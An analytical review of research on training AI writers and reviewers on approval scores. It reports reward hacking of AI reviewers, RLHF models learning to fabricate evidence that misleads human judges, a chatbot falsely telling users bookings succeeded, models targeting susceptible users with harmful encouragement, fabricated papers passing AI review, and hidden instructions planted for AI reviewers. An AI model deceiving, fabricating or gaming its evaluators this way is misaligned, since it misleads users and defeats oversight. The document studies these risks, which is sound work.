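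Another reason for doubt is that the researchers cut drafts short during preference training, after 18,000 tokens for the smallest writer and 10,000 for the other two. The papers and outlines in the writer's first training set averaged 28,000 tokens. If its drafts were about as long, many lost their last sections, where results and limitations usually appear. CycleReviewer had scored the whole paper, but the training may have acted mostly on the introduction and the method.

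The researchers checked whether the writer had just learned CycleReviewer's quirks. They trained a second reviewer on 782 papers that CycleReviewer had not been trained on, and it scored the writer's papers 5.29, compared with CycleReviewer's 5.36. (The text describes a drop of 0.14, but the table shows 0.07.) They take this to suggest that the writer had gained real research ability. The result is decent evidence against overfitting to one reviewer. But the second reviewer had the same base model, was trained on data from the same conference and year, and also could not tell whether an experiment had been run. A style that appeals to ICLR reviewers in general would pass this check as easily as better research. The researchers also don't report the second reviewer's score for the writer before preference training, so we can't tell how much of the 0.24-point gain carried over. Elsewhere they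 acknowledge that the writer could exploit the reward, for example by repeating patterns that CycleReviewer overvalues.

It is even less likely that the writer learned an audience model in the strongest sense. CycleReviewer imitates several reviewers, but the reward is always based on their average score, so the writer was in effect trained on one reader with fixed preferences. A direct test of persuasion would have the writer describe the same mixed results before and after preference training, and compare how the two versions treat the failures.

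### How developers train AI reviewers

CycleReviewer learned by imitating reviews. Later projects also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes reviews and a formula scores them. The developer writes that formula, so the developer has to decide what makes a review good.

One option is agreement with human scores. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, give the model a reward of

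exp( −(s − ŝ)² / 2σ² )

where s is the average human score for the paper and ŝ is the model's score. Here σ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls off. If σ is 1, a model that misses by half a point still earns 0.88 out of 1, while one that misses by three points earns 0.01.

Since many papers have average ratings between 5 and 6, a model can get a high reward by always guessing near the middle. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the stage where the model learns to imitate existing reviews, most of its ratings ended up around 6. Training on fewer papers with middling ratings and more with extreme ones helped a little, and combining this with imitation fixed the problem. A reviewer that rates everything around 6 would be very bad for training a writer like CycleResearcher. All drafts would get nearly the same score, but SimPO would still treat one draft in every pair as better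 than the other.

Rewarding the reviewer only for matching scores, with a penalty for missing sections, produced generic reviews. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a second language model as a judge, which compares each new review with a reference review and rewards the new one if it judges it better. The reviewer was thus trained partly to win another model's approval. A separate model rated the resulting reviews' depth of analysis at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.99 after imitation alone and 3.96 without the judge. On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, the rank correlation between the reviewer's scores and human scores was 0.63, up from 0.34 before reinforcement learning. A later section examines how well such agreement holds up.

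A developer can also reward features of the review. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, rewarded nine, including criticism, examples, praise, suggestions, and how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's. They trained one model with all nine weighted equally and another with weights fitted to people's choices between pairs of reviews. The fitted weights add up to 9, with 8.67 for word overlap, 0.16 for suggestions, and 0.11 for comments on importance and relevance. The other six features, including criticism, each received the minimum of 0.01.

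The second model followed its reward, and its reviews were long, redundant and hard to follow. People had probably liked reviews that discussed the paper in detail, which naturally reuse more of its words. Rewarding that overlap directly led the model to repeat the words without the useful detail. This is a small example of over-optimization, but it rests on Taechoyotin and Acuna's own reading of the output, with no test on human readers. The weights also came from a small sample of about 130 comparisons. Taechoyotin and Acuna think criticism counted for so little because people experience it as negative. If so, a reviewer that learns from people's preferences may be too gentle, and a writer trained on its scores would be rewarded less for fixing its mistakes.

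Some newer reviewers are trained with rewards for more than the general quality of the prose. *REM-CTX* (2026) adds rewards for comments that correspond to the paper's figures and to outside information about its novelty. Wu and colleagues describe GoodPoint, which uses authors' responses to identify comments that were valid and actionable. Authors are well placed to know whether a criticism is right, but they have an interest in denying it.

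ICLR authors can revise their papers during the discussion, so even a human reviewer's final score may refer to a different text from the one the reviewer first read. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes matching each initial submission with its initial reviews and scores for this reason. The CycleReviewer team used source files from arXiv, a public archive of preprints, when they were available, and those may be later versions. A model trained on revised papers paired with reviews of the originals could learn to criticize problems that have already been fixed.

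### Rewarding an advocate

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write reviews and another to write rebuttals, the authors' replies to a review. They collected about 185,000 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and used 72,000 for training. The rebuttal model, InternAdvocate, receives the manuscript and one review, searches for related papers, and answers the review point by point.

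Its reward has four parts:

| Part | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Resemblance | Closeness in meaning to the rebuttal that the human authors wrote |
| Format | The required sections, and a length between 2,000 and 10,000 characters |
| Search | One or two searches for literature, with penalties for none or too many |
| Citations | Consistent references, all of which the model actually retrieved |

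InternAdvocate gets no direct reward for being right and no reward for changing the reviewer's mind. Changing the reviewer's mind couldn't be rewarded because Su and colleagues left the final ratings out of the data, since those ratings usually reflect the discussion and may not fit the original review. Training therefore treats a rebuttal that won over the reviewer and one that annoyed the reviewer as equally good examples to imitate.

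Still, people write rebuttals to persuade, and a model that imitates those rebuttals will pick up some of their methods. The reward may also encourage made-up evidence. Authors often answer a criticism by running another experiment and reporting the result. InternAdvocate can search the literature but can't run experiments, so the easiest way for it to produce a similar reply would be to invent a result. The citation check wouldn't catch this, because it only verifies that the model found the papers it cites, not that they support its argument. Su and colleagues say they occasionally see fabricated citations or misattributed claims, and they suggest better tests for both.

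Most of InternAdvocate's improvement seems to have come from a more mundane change in how it cited papers. Before training, it often cited papers it hadn't retrieved, and afterwards it rarely did, which is a real but narrow gain in accuracy. When the test scores for the parts of the reward are added up, better citations account for about five-sixths of the total improvement, and closer resemblance to human authors for less than a tenth.

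Human judges preferred InternAdvocate's rebuttal to the original authors' in 80% of comparisons, a modest increase from 70% for the same model before training. Every percentage in these comparisons is a multiple of five, which may mean that each system was judged only about 20 times. If so, the increase amounts to two judgments. The judges considered correctness along with depth, clarity and rigor in a single overall choice, so their preferences can't show whether training made the rebuttals more accurate.

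Su and colleagues propose training reviewers and advocates against each other in future work. If the advocate were rewarded whenever the reviewer raised a score, training would encourage arguments that work on reviewers, whether or not they are sound. If it faced many different reviewers, training would also encourage it to tell them apart, which CycleResearcher's training never did.

### Other writers trained on review scores

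Published examples of writers trained this way seem rare. An April 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues lists four systems under reinforcement learning. CycleResearcher trains a writer, and the other three train reviewers. Because the survey is about peer review, it may leave out systems whose developers think of them as writing tools. Companies may also train such writers without publishing their work.

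Developers already have the components to train more paper writers on a simulated reviewer's score. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) describes models that score scientific text against a written rubric. In the first stage of training, the model earns a reward for matching the correct score in its training data. In the second, it reconsiders its own judgment, earning the highest reward for correcting a wrong score and a harsh penalty for abandoning a right one. A developer could use such a model to reward a writer, and could change the rubric without collecting new reviews. But a score counts as correct if it matches the training data, so a writer could still score well with a false claim if similar claims received high scores in that data.

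None of these projects compares a paper writer's correctness before and after training on review scores. The closest measure for CycleResearcher is the soundness rating from experts, who judged the text alone. Except in the one example with real code, there were no experiments to rerun.

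## Training models on the approval of human judges

Correctness is much easier to measure on tasks with a known answer than on papers like CycleResearcher's. Researchers have trained models to win human judges' approval on reading questions and programming problems, then measured approval and correctness separately. Others have trained models on simulated users' ratings, or chosen a chatbot's replies by how much they were expected to change people's opinions. None of these experiments used research papers.

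### Wrong answers that judges approve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on approval. The reward usually comes from a reward model that imitates human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether this training teaches models to mislead people. It used small models, with about seven billion parameters.

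The first task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. One imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments with no time limit. The other was based on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

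The second task used programming problems from APPS, each with about 34 unit tests that run a program on one input and check the output. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how they saw their judges work. The judges wrote two or three simple tests per program, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and a judge's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two judges' verdicts.

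For the final measurements, 35 freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

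| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report that judges' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60%.

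For programs, the judges' approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount. If correctness stayed flat, nearly all the extra approval went to incorrect programs. With the first reading reward, the judges' error rate rose much more than approval did, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

The judges put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before (558 seconds against 540).

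Wen and colleagues read the judges' comments to find out what had fooled them. Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer better, and one judge cited made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error.

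The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clearly organized, and judges could easily find the mistake.

I doubt that the programming model learned persuasion in any ordinary sense. Its reward depended only on two tests, not on how readable the code was, so the tangled logic was probably a side effect. The model learned to pass simple tests, which the judges happened to write. The reading model is a better example of learned persuasion, because its reward depended on the argument. But neither model received any information about its judges, so this experiment couldn't show a model adapting to different readers.

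Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, but approval rose only a little or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. The reading comprehension model got better at choosing answers but not at explaining them, and judges often said they were unsure. A paper-writing model trained only on correctness might also leave reviewers unsure.

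### A dispute over the training code

These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

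This criticism doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but it is now uncertain whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. One corrected experiment can't settle that for all three, but until someone repeats the others, the large increases in the table are weak evidence about standard training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence for the general effect that doesn't depend on this code. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Paltering matters most for papers, because a writer can play down failed results without saying anything false.

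OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also summarizes earlier work on preference data, which found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their own beliefs and that optimizing for those preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of the truth.

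### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model trained on approval learns to tell its judges apart. This is the most direct evidence on audience modeling. (Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, is also one of Wen and colleagues' critics.)

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, the same kind of model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training then made the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

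In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea.

The test of targeting used a therapy-like setting. Some simulated users were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to gamble, drink or steal, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model also received notes on each user's character, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

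Those notes made the task easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues and made half of the users susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to mislead the users who liked red, and learned it faster than it had from notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.

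In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. With equal numbers of each, about 78% of users got the treatment their kind rewarded. The writer in the earlier example is roughly as accurate, guessing a reviewer's field correctly three times in four.

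Such rough guesses would probably not improve a model's ratings if susceptible users were rare. If they made up 2% of users, a model with the same error rates would mislead 15 susceptible users in every thousand, along with 196 others who would give it bad ratings. Williams and colleagues make the general point that a model's best choice when it is unsure depends on how common each kind of user is. The result for 2% therefore depends on clear cues, because the result without cues depends on there being many susceptible users.

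This evidence falls somewhere in the middle of the three senses of an audience model. A model that encourages users who like red has two memorized ways of replying and a rule for choosing between them, and it doesn't need any idea of what the user believes. When the opening messages are identical, the model also has to get information about the user from the conversation and act on it. But the users were still of the two kinds used in training, and a reusable model of readers should also work for new kinds.

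The models' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they intended to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. In rare cases, it openly stated harmful motives.

Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but failed in the booking one. There, another model removed conversations it judged harmful, and the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to nudge users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

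The users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it would with real people. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2, also learned harmful behavior from such ratings.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

The largest experiments with real people are about political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers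 on a sample.

Researchers compared two ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. In the first, they trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This second method selects among replies without changing the chatbot's weights.

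| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion, against no selection | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, against no imitation | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information, against asking it for facts | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

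The first two rows come from the same open models, so their results differ because of the method. Selecting for persuasion made a model more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitating successful persuaders made it more accurate and hardly more persuasive. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't described what it changed in enough detail to tell whether training on approval was the cause.

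It is less clear why accuracy fell. Across the conditions, models were about 0.30 points more persuasive for each additional factual claim they made, and models that made many claims also tended to get more of them wrong. In the third row, a model told to make things up did no better, which suggests that falsehood isn't persuasive in itself. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean toward treating inaccuracy as a byproduct. But selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably rewarding something else too.

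Background information about participants made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the chatbots were. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the participant's age, gender and political party. On average this added 0.43 points of persuasion, and no version added more than one point. The chatbots could already respond to whatever the participant wrote, so the result measures only what the background information added. This is a reason to doubt that detailed knowledge of the audience would raise a writer's scores very much, at least with readers like these.

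A newer study shows why readers may not correct the problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were instructed to persuade with information but had no special training for it. They changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

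The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the human replies, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75).

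The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A reward based on such judgments would do little to discourage false claims.

The participants were paid volunteers from online surveys. Among those the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 2026 study is also about persuasive prompting, so it can't show what training on approval would do.

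Two other papers describe training of that kind. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes how misalignment emerges when models compete for the purchases, votes and attention of simulated audiences. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes misaligned behavior much more common when the reward depends only on how far beliefs shift. This behavior includes fabrication, some of which is deception and some hallucination, where a model makes things up without trying to deceive.

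The October paper also tested remedies. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounts for alignment made models both better behaved and more persuasive, so there needn't be a trade-off. But such a reward requires someone who can recognize bad behavior, which for a research paper may mean having access to the logs.

### From these judges to peer reviewers

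Peer reviewers are experts and can spend hours on a paper. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their judges' time or expertise, so their results don't show how much either would help. I expect both to help with flaws that are visible in the text, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the table. More time may help less than I expect, though, because the first reading reward imitated people who had no time limit, and training on it still produced wrong answers that other judges approved.

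The 2026 persuasion study offers a little indirect evidence that expertise may reduce AI's persuasive advantage. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 with people who knew more. However, the participants were members of the public who had followed a political issue more or less closely, not experts reviewing papers in their own field.

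Reviewers are in one way worse off than the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who could reread the passage or run the program. A reviewer who has only a PDF is more like the user in the booking experiment, who can't see the error message. That user will discover the error at the airport, but a made-up result can go undetected until somebody tries to repeat the experiment.

Targeting individual reviewers should be difficult at first. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. Authors don't know who their reviewers are either, so a writer could learn what works on reviewers in general but would know little about any one of them. Once the reviews arrive, the writer can see from each one what that reviewer knows and cares about.

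A persuasive model also has more opportunity to sway reviewers in discussion than in the paper itself. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation with an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A rebuttal can answer one person's objections with as many claims as the format allows, while a paper is a fixed text with a page limit. If approval training does teach persuasion, I would look for the effect first in rebuttals.

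Reviewers also start from a one-sided document, since authors write papers to make a case. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers they accepted were most often wrong when they had read only an argument in favor, and least often wrong when they had read about both merits and drawbacks. Review forms ask for weaknesses, which should help, but a writer trained on approval has little reason to supply them, so reviewers would have to find them on their own.

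## Fabricated and reworded papers given to AI reviewers

Researchers can test what an AI reviewer's score rewards without training a writer, by writing or rewriting a paper once and having AI reviewers score it. This shows what a writer trained on the score would be rewarded for learning, but not whether any writer has learned it. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid, but the experiments below rely on text that a human reader would also see.

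### Papers with no experiments behind them

The most extreme version of the test uses papers about research that never happened. For *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose 25 topics in AI research and write papers on them, inventing the data, plots and tables. They adapted The AI Scientist's software, keeping its basic writing instructions and removing the part that runs experiments. GPT-5 wrote about 100 papers with each of five strategies and about 100 more with all five combined.

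Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and each paper passed or failed on their average overall score. To set the passing score, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and derived two thresholds. The first, 7 out of 10, came closest to reproducing the conference's 31.73% acceptance rate. The second, 6.667, was the lowest score at which papers with that score or higher had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

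| What the writer did | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Included a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
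| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the higher threshold, even the least successful strategy did about as well as real submissions were supposed to. Claiming very large improvements did twice as well.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the order of the strategies. The average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third, so 6.667 and 7 are neighboring values. Moving the acceptance cutoff from one to the other still changes the acceptance rate by 15 to 18 points in every setup, because many of the fabricated papers scored right at the border. The acceptance rate for real papers is also uncertain. It was measured on only 200 papers, and the researchers' own error bound allows it to be off by as much as 11 points.

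Rhetoric alone doesn't explain the first row, because the papers in it also reported better results. A method that really beat its best competitor by a wide margin would deserve a higher score, so the 67% mostly shows that these reviewers take reported numbers at face value, as human reviewers often have to. The polished papers are closer to a test of style, and they did 23 points worse.

Jiang and colleagues didn't include fabricated papers written neutrally, so we can't tell how much the strategies added to what GPT-5 would have achieved by simply making up a plausible paper. They also didn't compare the AI reviewers with human ones.

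### Concerns that didn't lower the score

GPT-5 also read the reviews and marked those that raised a concern about integrity, such as results that looked fabricated. Nearly all of these came from o3, which raised such concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the strategy. The other two models did so for 8% or fewer.

The AI reviewers often gave accepting scores to papers they had raised concerns about. o3 did so for between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. For o4-mini, the share reached 100% in three of the six setups, but it had flagged only a handful of papers in each of those three.

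These concerns are also weaker evidence of detection than they look. In a mixed set of 100 papers, half real and half fabricated, at least one reviewer raised a concern about 57% of them. That is higher than the rate for any of the six groups of fabricated papers, so the reviewers probably questioned real papers at least as often. (Asking them explicitly to look for fabrication helped little.)

The gap between a reviewer's comments and its score matters a lot when training a writer. CycleResearcher's reward was only the average score. With reviewers like o3, such a reward would include the accepting score but not the warning, so it wouldn't discourage whatever the writer did to prompt the warning.

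More reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how often a panel's random variation puts a paper on the wrong side of the threshold:

P(wrong side) ≤ exp( −Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ) )

M is the number of reviewers, γ is the distance between the threshold and the panel's average score over many runs, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and b − a is the length of the scale. For a paper one point from the threshold, with a variance of 1 and a scale from 1 to 10, the bound is 69% for three reviewers and 2% for thirty.

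But "wrong" here means different from the decision the same panel would make if its random variation averaged out. If the panel's long-run average score for a fabricated paper is 8, a bigger panel will accept that paper more reliably. The bound also assumes that reviewers vary independently, and it doesn't account for shared weaknesses, of which three models from one company may have quite a few.

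The writer in this experiment never saw a review, and its instructions told it which strategy to use. The high acceptance rates therefore show that reviewers would reward exaggerated results, but the experiment didn't test whether a writer would discover this by itself.

### One automatic rewrite of a real paper

With real papers, researchers can ask the narrower question of whether rewording alone changes the score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, each in a single pass, for about $0.25 per paper. They call this paper laundering.

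Baumann and colleagues first had an AI reviewer score the original paper. They then gave a rewriting model the paper's source text, the review and the score, and instructed it to produce a version that would score higher. Finally, the AI reviewer scored the new PDF. They repeated this for all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

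Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and in nearly every condition the increase was too consistent to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than the other model's with every reviewer. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that language models favor text from their own family.

Because the papers were a random sample, the gain can't come from picking papers that had been unlucky the first time. To find out what had changed, the researchers counted the words that the rewrites added and removed:

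| Kind of word | Added per paper | Removed per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("may", "suggests") | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Emphasis ("strong", "robust") | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| Transitions ("however", "therefore") | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| Common academic filler ("novel", "framework") | 218.9 | 223.7 |

Baumann and colleagues report the first two rows as increases of 78% and 45%. Those percentages compare additions with removals, so they don't mean that a rewritten paper contained 78% more hedges. Rewriting added a net of about 23 hedges and 10 emphatic words per paper.

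They take this as evidence that the rewriting was mainly stylistic. That is probably true of the emphasis, but the hedges are harder to interpret. Replacing "shows" with "suggests" changes how much a paper claims, and makes it more accurate if the original claimed too much. The instructions asked for claims of appropriate scope, so some of these edits may have been improvements. Counting words also can't show which edits raised the score.

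Baumann and colleagues also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most edits were again stylistic, with more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the contributions. But one rewrite gained an ablation study with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no proof in the original. A third answered imaginary questions from reviewers. One paper, about a method for making undetectable deepfakes, gained a section on its effects on society, which the researchers concede may have been a good idea.

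The made-up ablation is not very surprising, because the instructions told the rewriter to add comparisons and details that the reviewer had found missing, and the rewriter could not run experiments. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from invented evidence, so this was not a presentation-only revision. Five papers chosen for their large gains can't show how common such inventions were in the other 55.

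### Pushing the same paper in opposite directions

A language model's rewrite can raise a paper's score for at least two reasons. It shifts the text in some direction, such as toward bolder claims, and it replaces the authors' prose with the model's, which a reviewer might prefer whatever the direction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, separated these effects by rewriting every paper in both directions.

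The researchers took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed names and other identifying details. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper along six dimensions of rhetoric. For each dimension, they made two versions of the original, one in what the researchers call the positive direction and one in the negative direction. This produced 2,880 rewrites. Further experiments with combined and repeated rewriting brought the total to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals.

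Five models reviewed them without being told which version they were reading: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each used both a standard set of instructions and a strict one.

Suppose that being rewritten changes a paper's score by r, whatever the direction, and that the direction adds d one way and subtracts d the other. Then

positive change = r + d

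negative change = r − d

Half the sum of the two changes is r, and half the difference is d. Applying this to the average changes that Li and colleagues report gives the last two columns of this table:

| Dimension (positive / negative direction) | Positive version | Negative version | r, from rewriting | d, from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing (stress the favorable comparisons / play them down) | +0.29 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
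| Novelty stance (assertive / cautious) | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Scope (broad / tied to the settings tested) | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contributions (signposted / woven into the text) | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Technical language (formal / plain) | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Vocabulary and syntax (sophisticated / simple) | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The row on contributions shows why the second version is worth testing. Signposted papers gained 0.19, but papers also gained a little when the rewriter did the opposite, so by this calculation most of the 0.19 came from the rewriting. Someone who tested only the signposted version would miss this and recommend signposting.

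The split assumes that the positive and negative rewrites are equally strong. If most authors already write about as assertively as reviewers like, more assertiveness would help little and more caution would hurt a lot, which would look like a negative r. The gap between the two versions doesn't require equal strength, only that rewriting itself has the same effect in both directions. Evidence framing and novelty stance still have the largest gaps, followed by scope. For each of the three, the positive version beat the negative one on more than 100 of the 120 papers.

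The effects are small on a ten-point scale, but a small change matters near a cutoff. The share of reviews with a score of 6 or higher differed between the two versions by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. The effects also varied widely between models. At the extremes, stressing the evidence raised the average score by 0.93 in one combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions, and cautious novelty claims lowered it by 0.73 in another.

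Some rewrites expected to raise scores lowered them. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and reviewers had the standard instructions, Qwen scored the positive versions 0.28 points higher on average, while Sonnet 5 scored them about 0.20 lower. Under standard instructions, the average change across all twelve kinds of rewriting, both rewriters and all five reviewers was +0.003, so having a capable language model rewrite a paper does not by itself raise its score.

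In the study by Li and colleagues, the closest equivalent to Baumann and colleagues' experiment is a rewrite that pushes all six dimensions in the positive direction at once. Under standard instructions, it gained 0.29 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.02 when GPT-5.5 did. Baumann and colleagues found a larger gain, 0.45 points, with two earlier GPT models that were allowed to add content and were given a review listing what was missing. The review may not explain the difference, since Li and colleagues found that a second rewrite did no better on average with a review than without one. Added content could explain part of it, but the two experiments also used different reviewers and instructions.

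### Low scores that rise anyway

The effects were similar whether people had rated the papers highly or poorly. They depended much more on the AI reviewer's own first score. Under standard instructions, stressing the evidence raised scores that had started between 1 and 3 by 1.05 points and lowered scores that had started between 8 and 10 by 0.19 points.

Chance could explain much of why weak papers seem to gain the most from better framing. Li and colleagues mostly collected one review per manuscript, so each score is partly luck. A paper with a very low first score is more likely than most to have been unlucky, so its next score will tend to be higher even if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, known as regression to the mean, may be part of the explanation, along with the limits of the scale.

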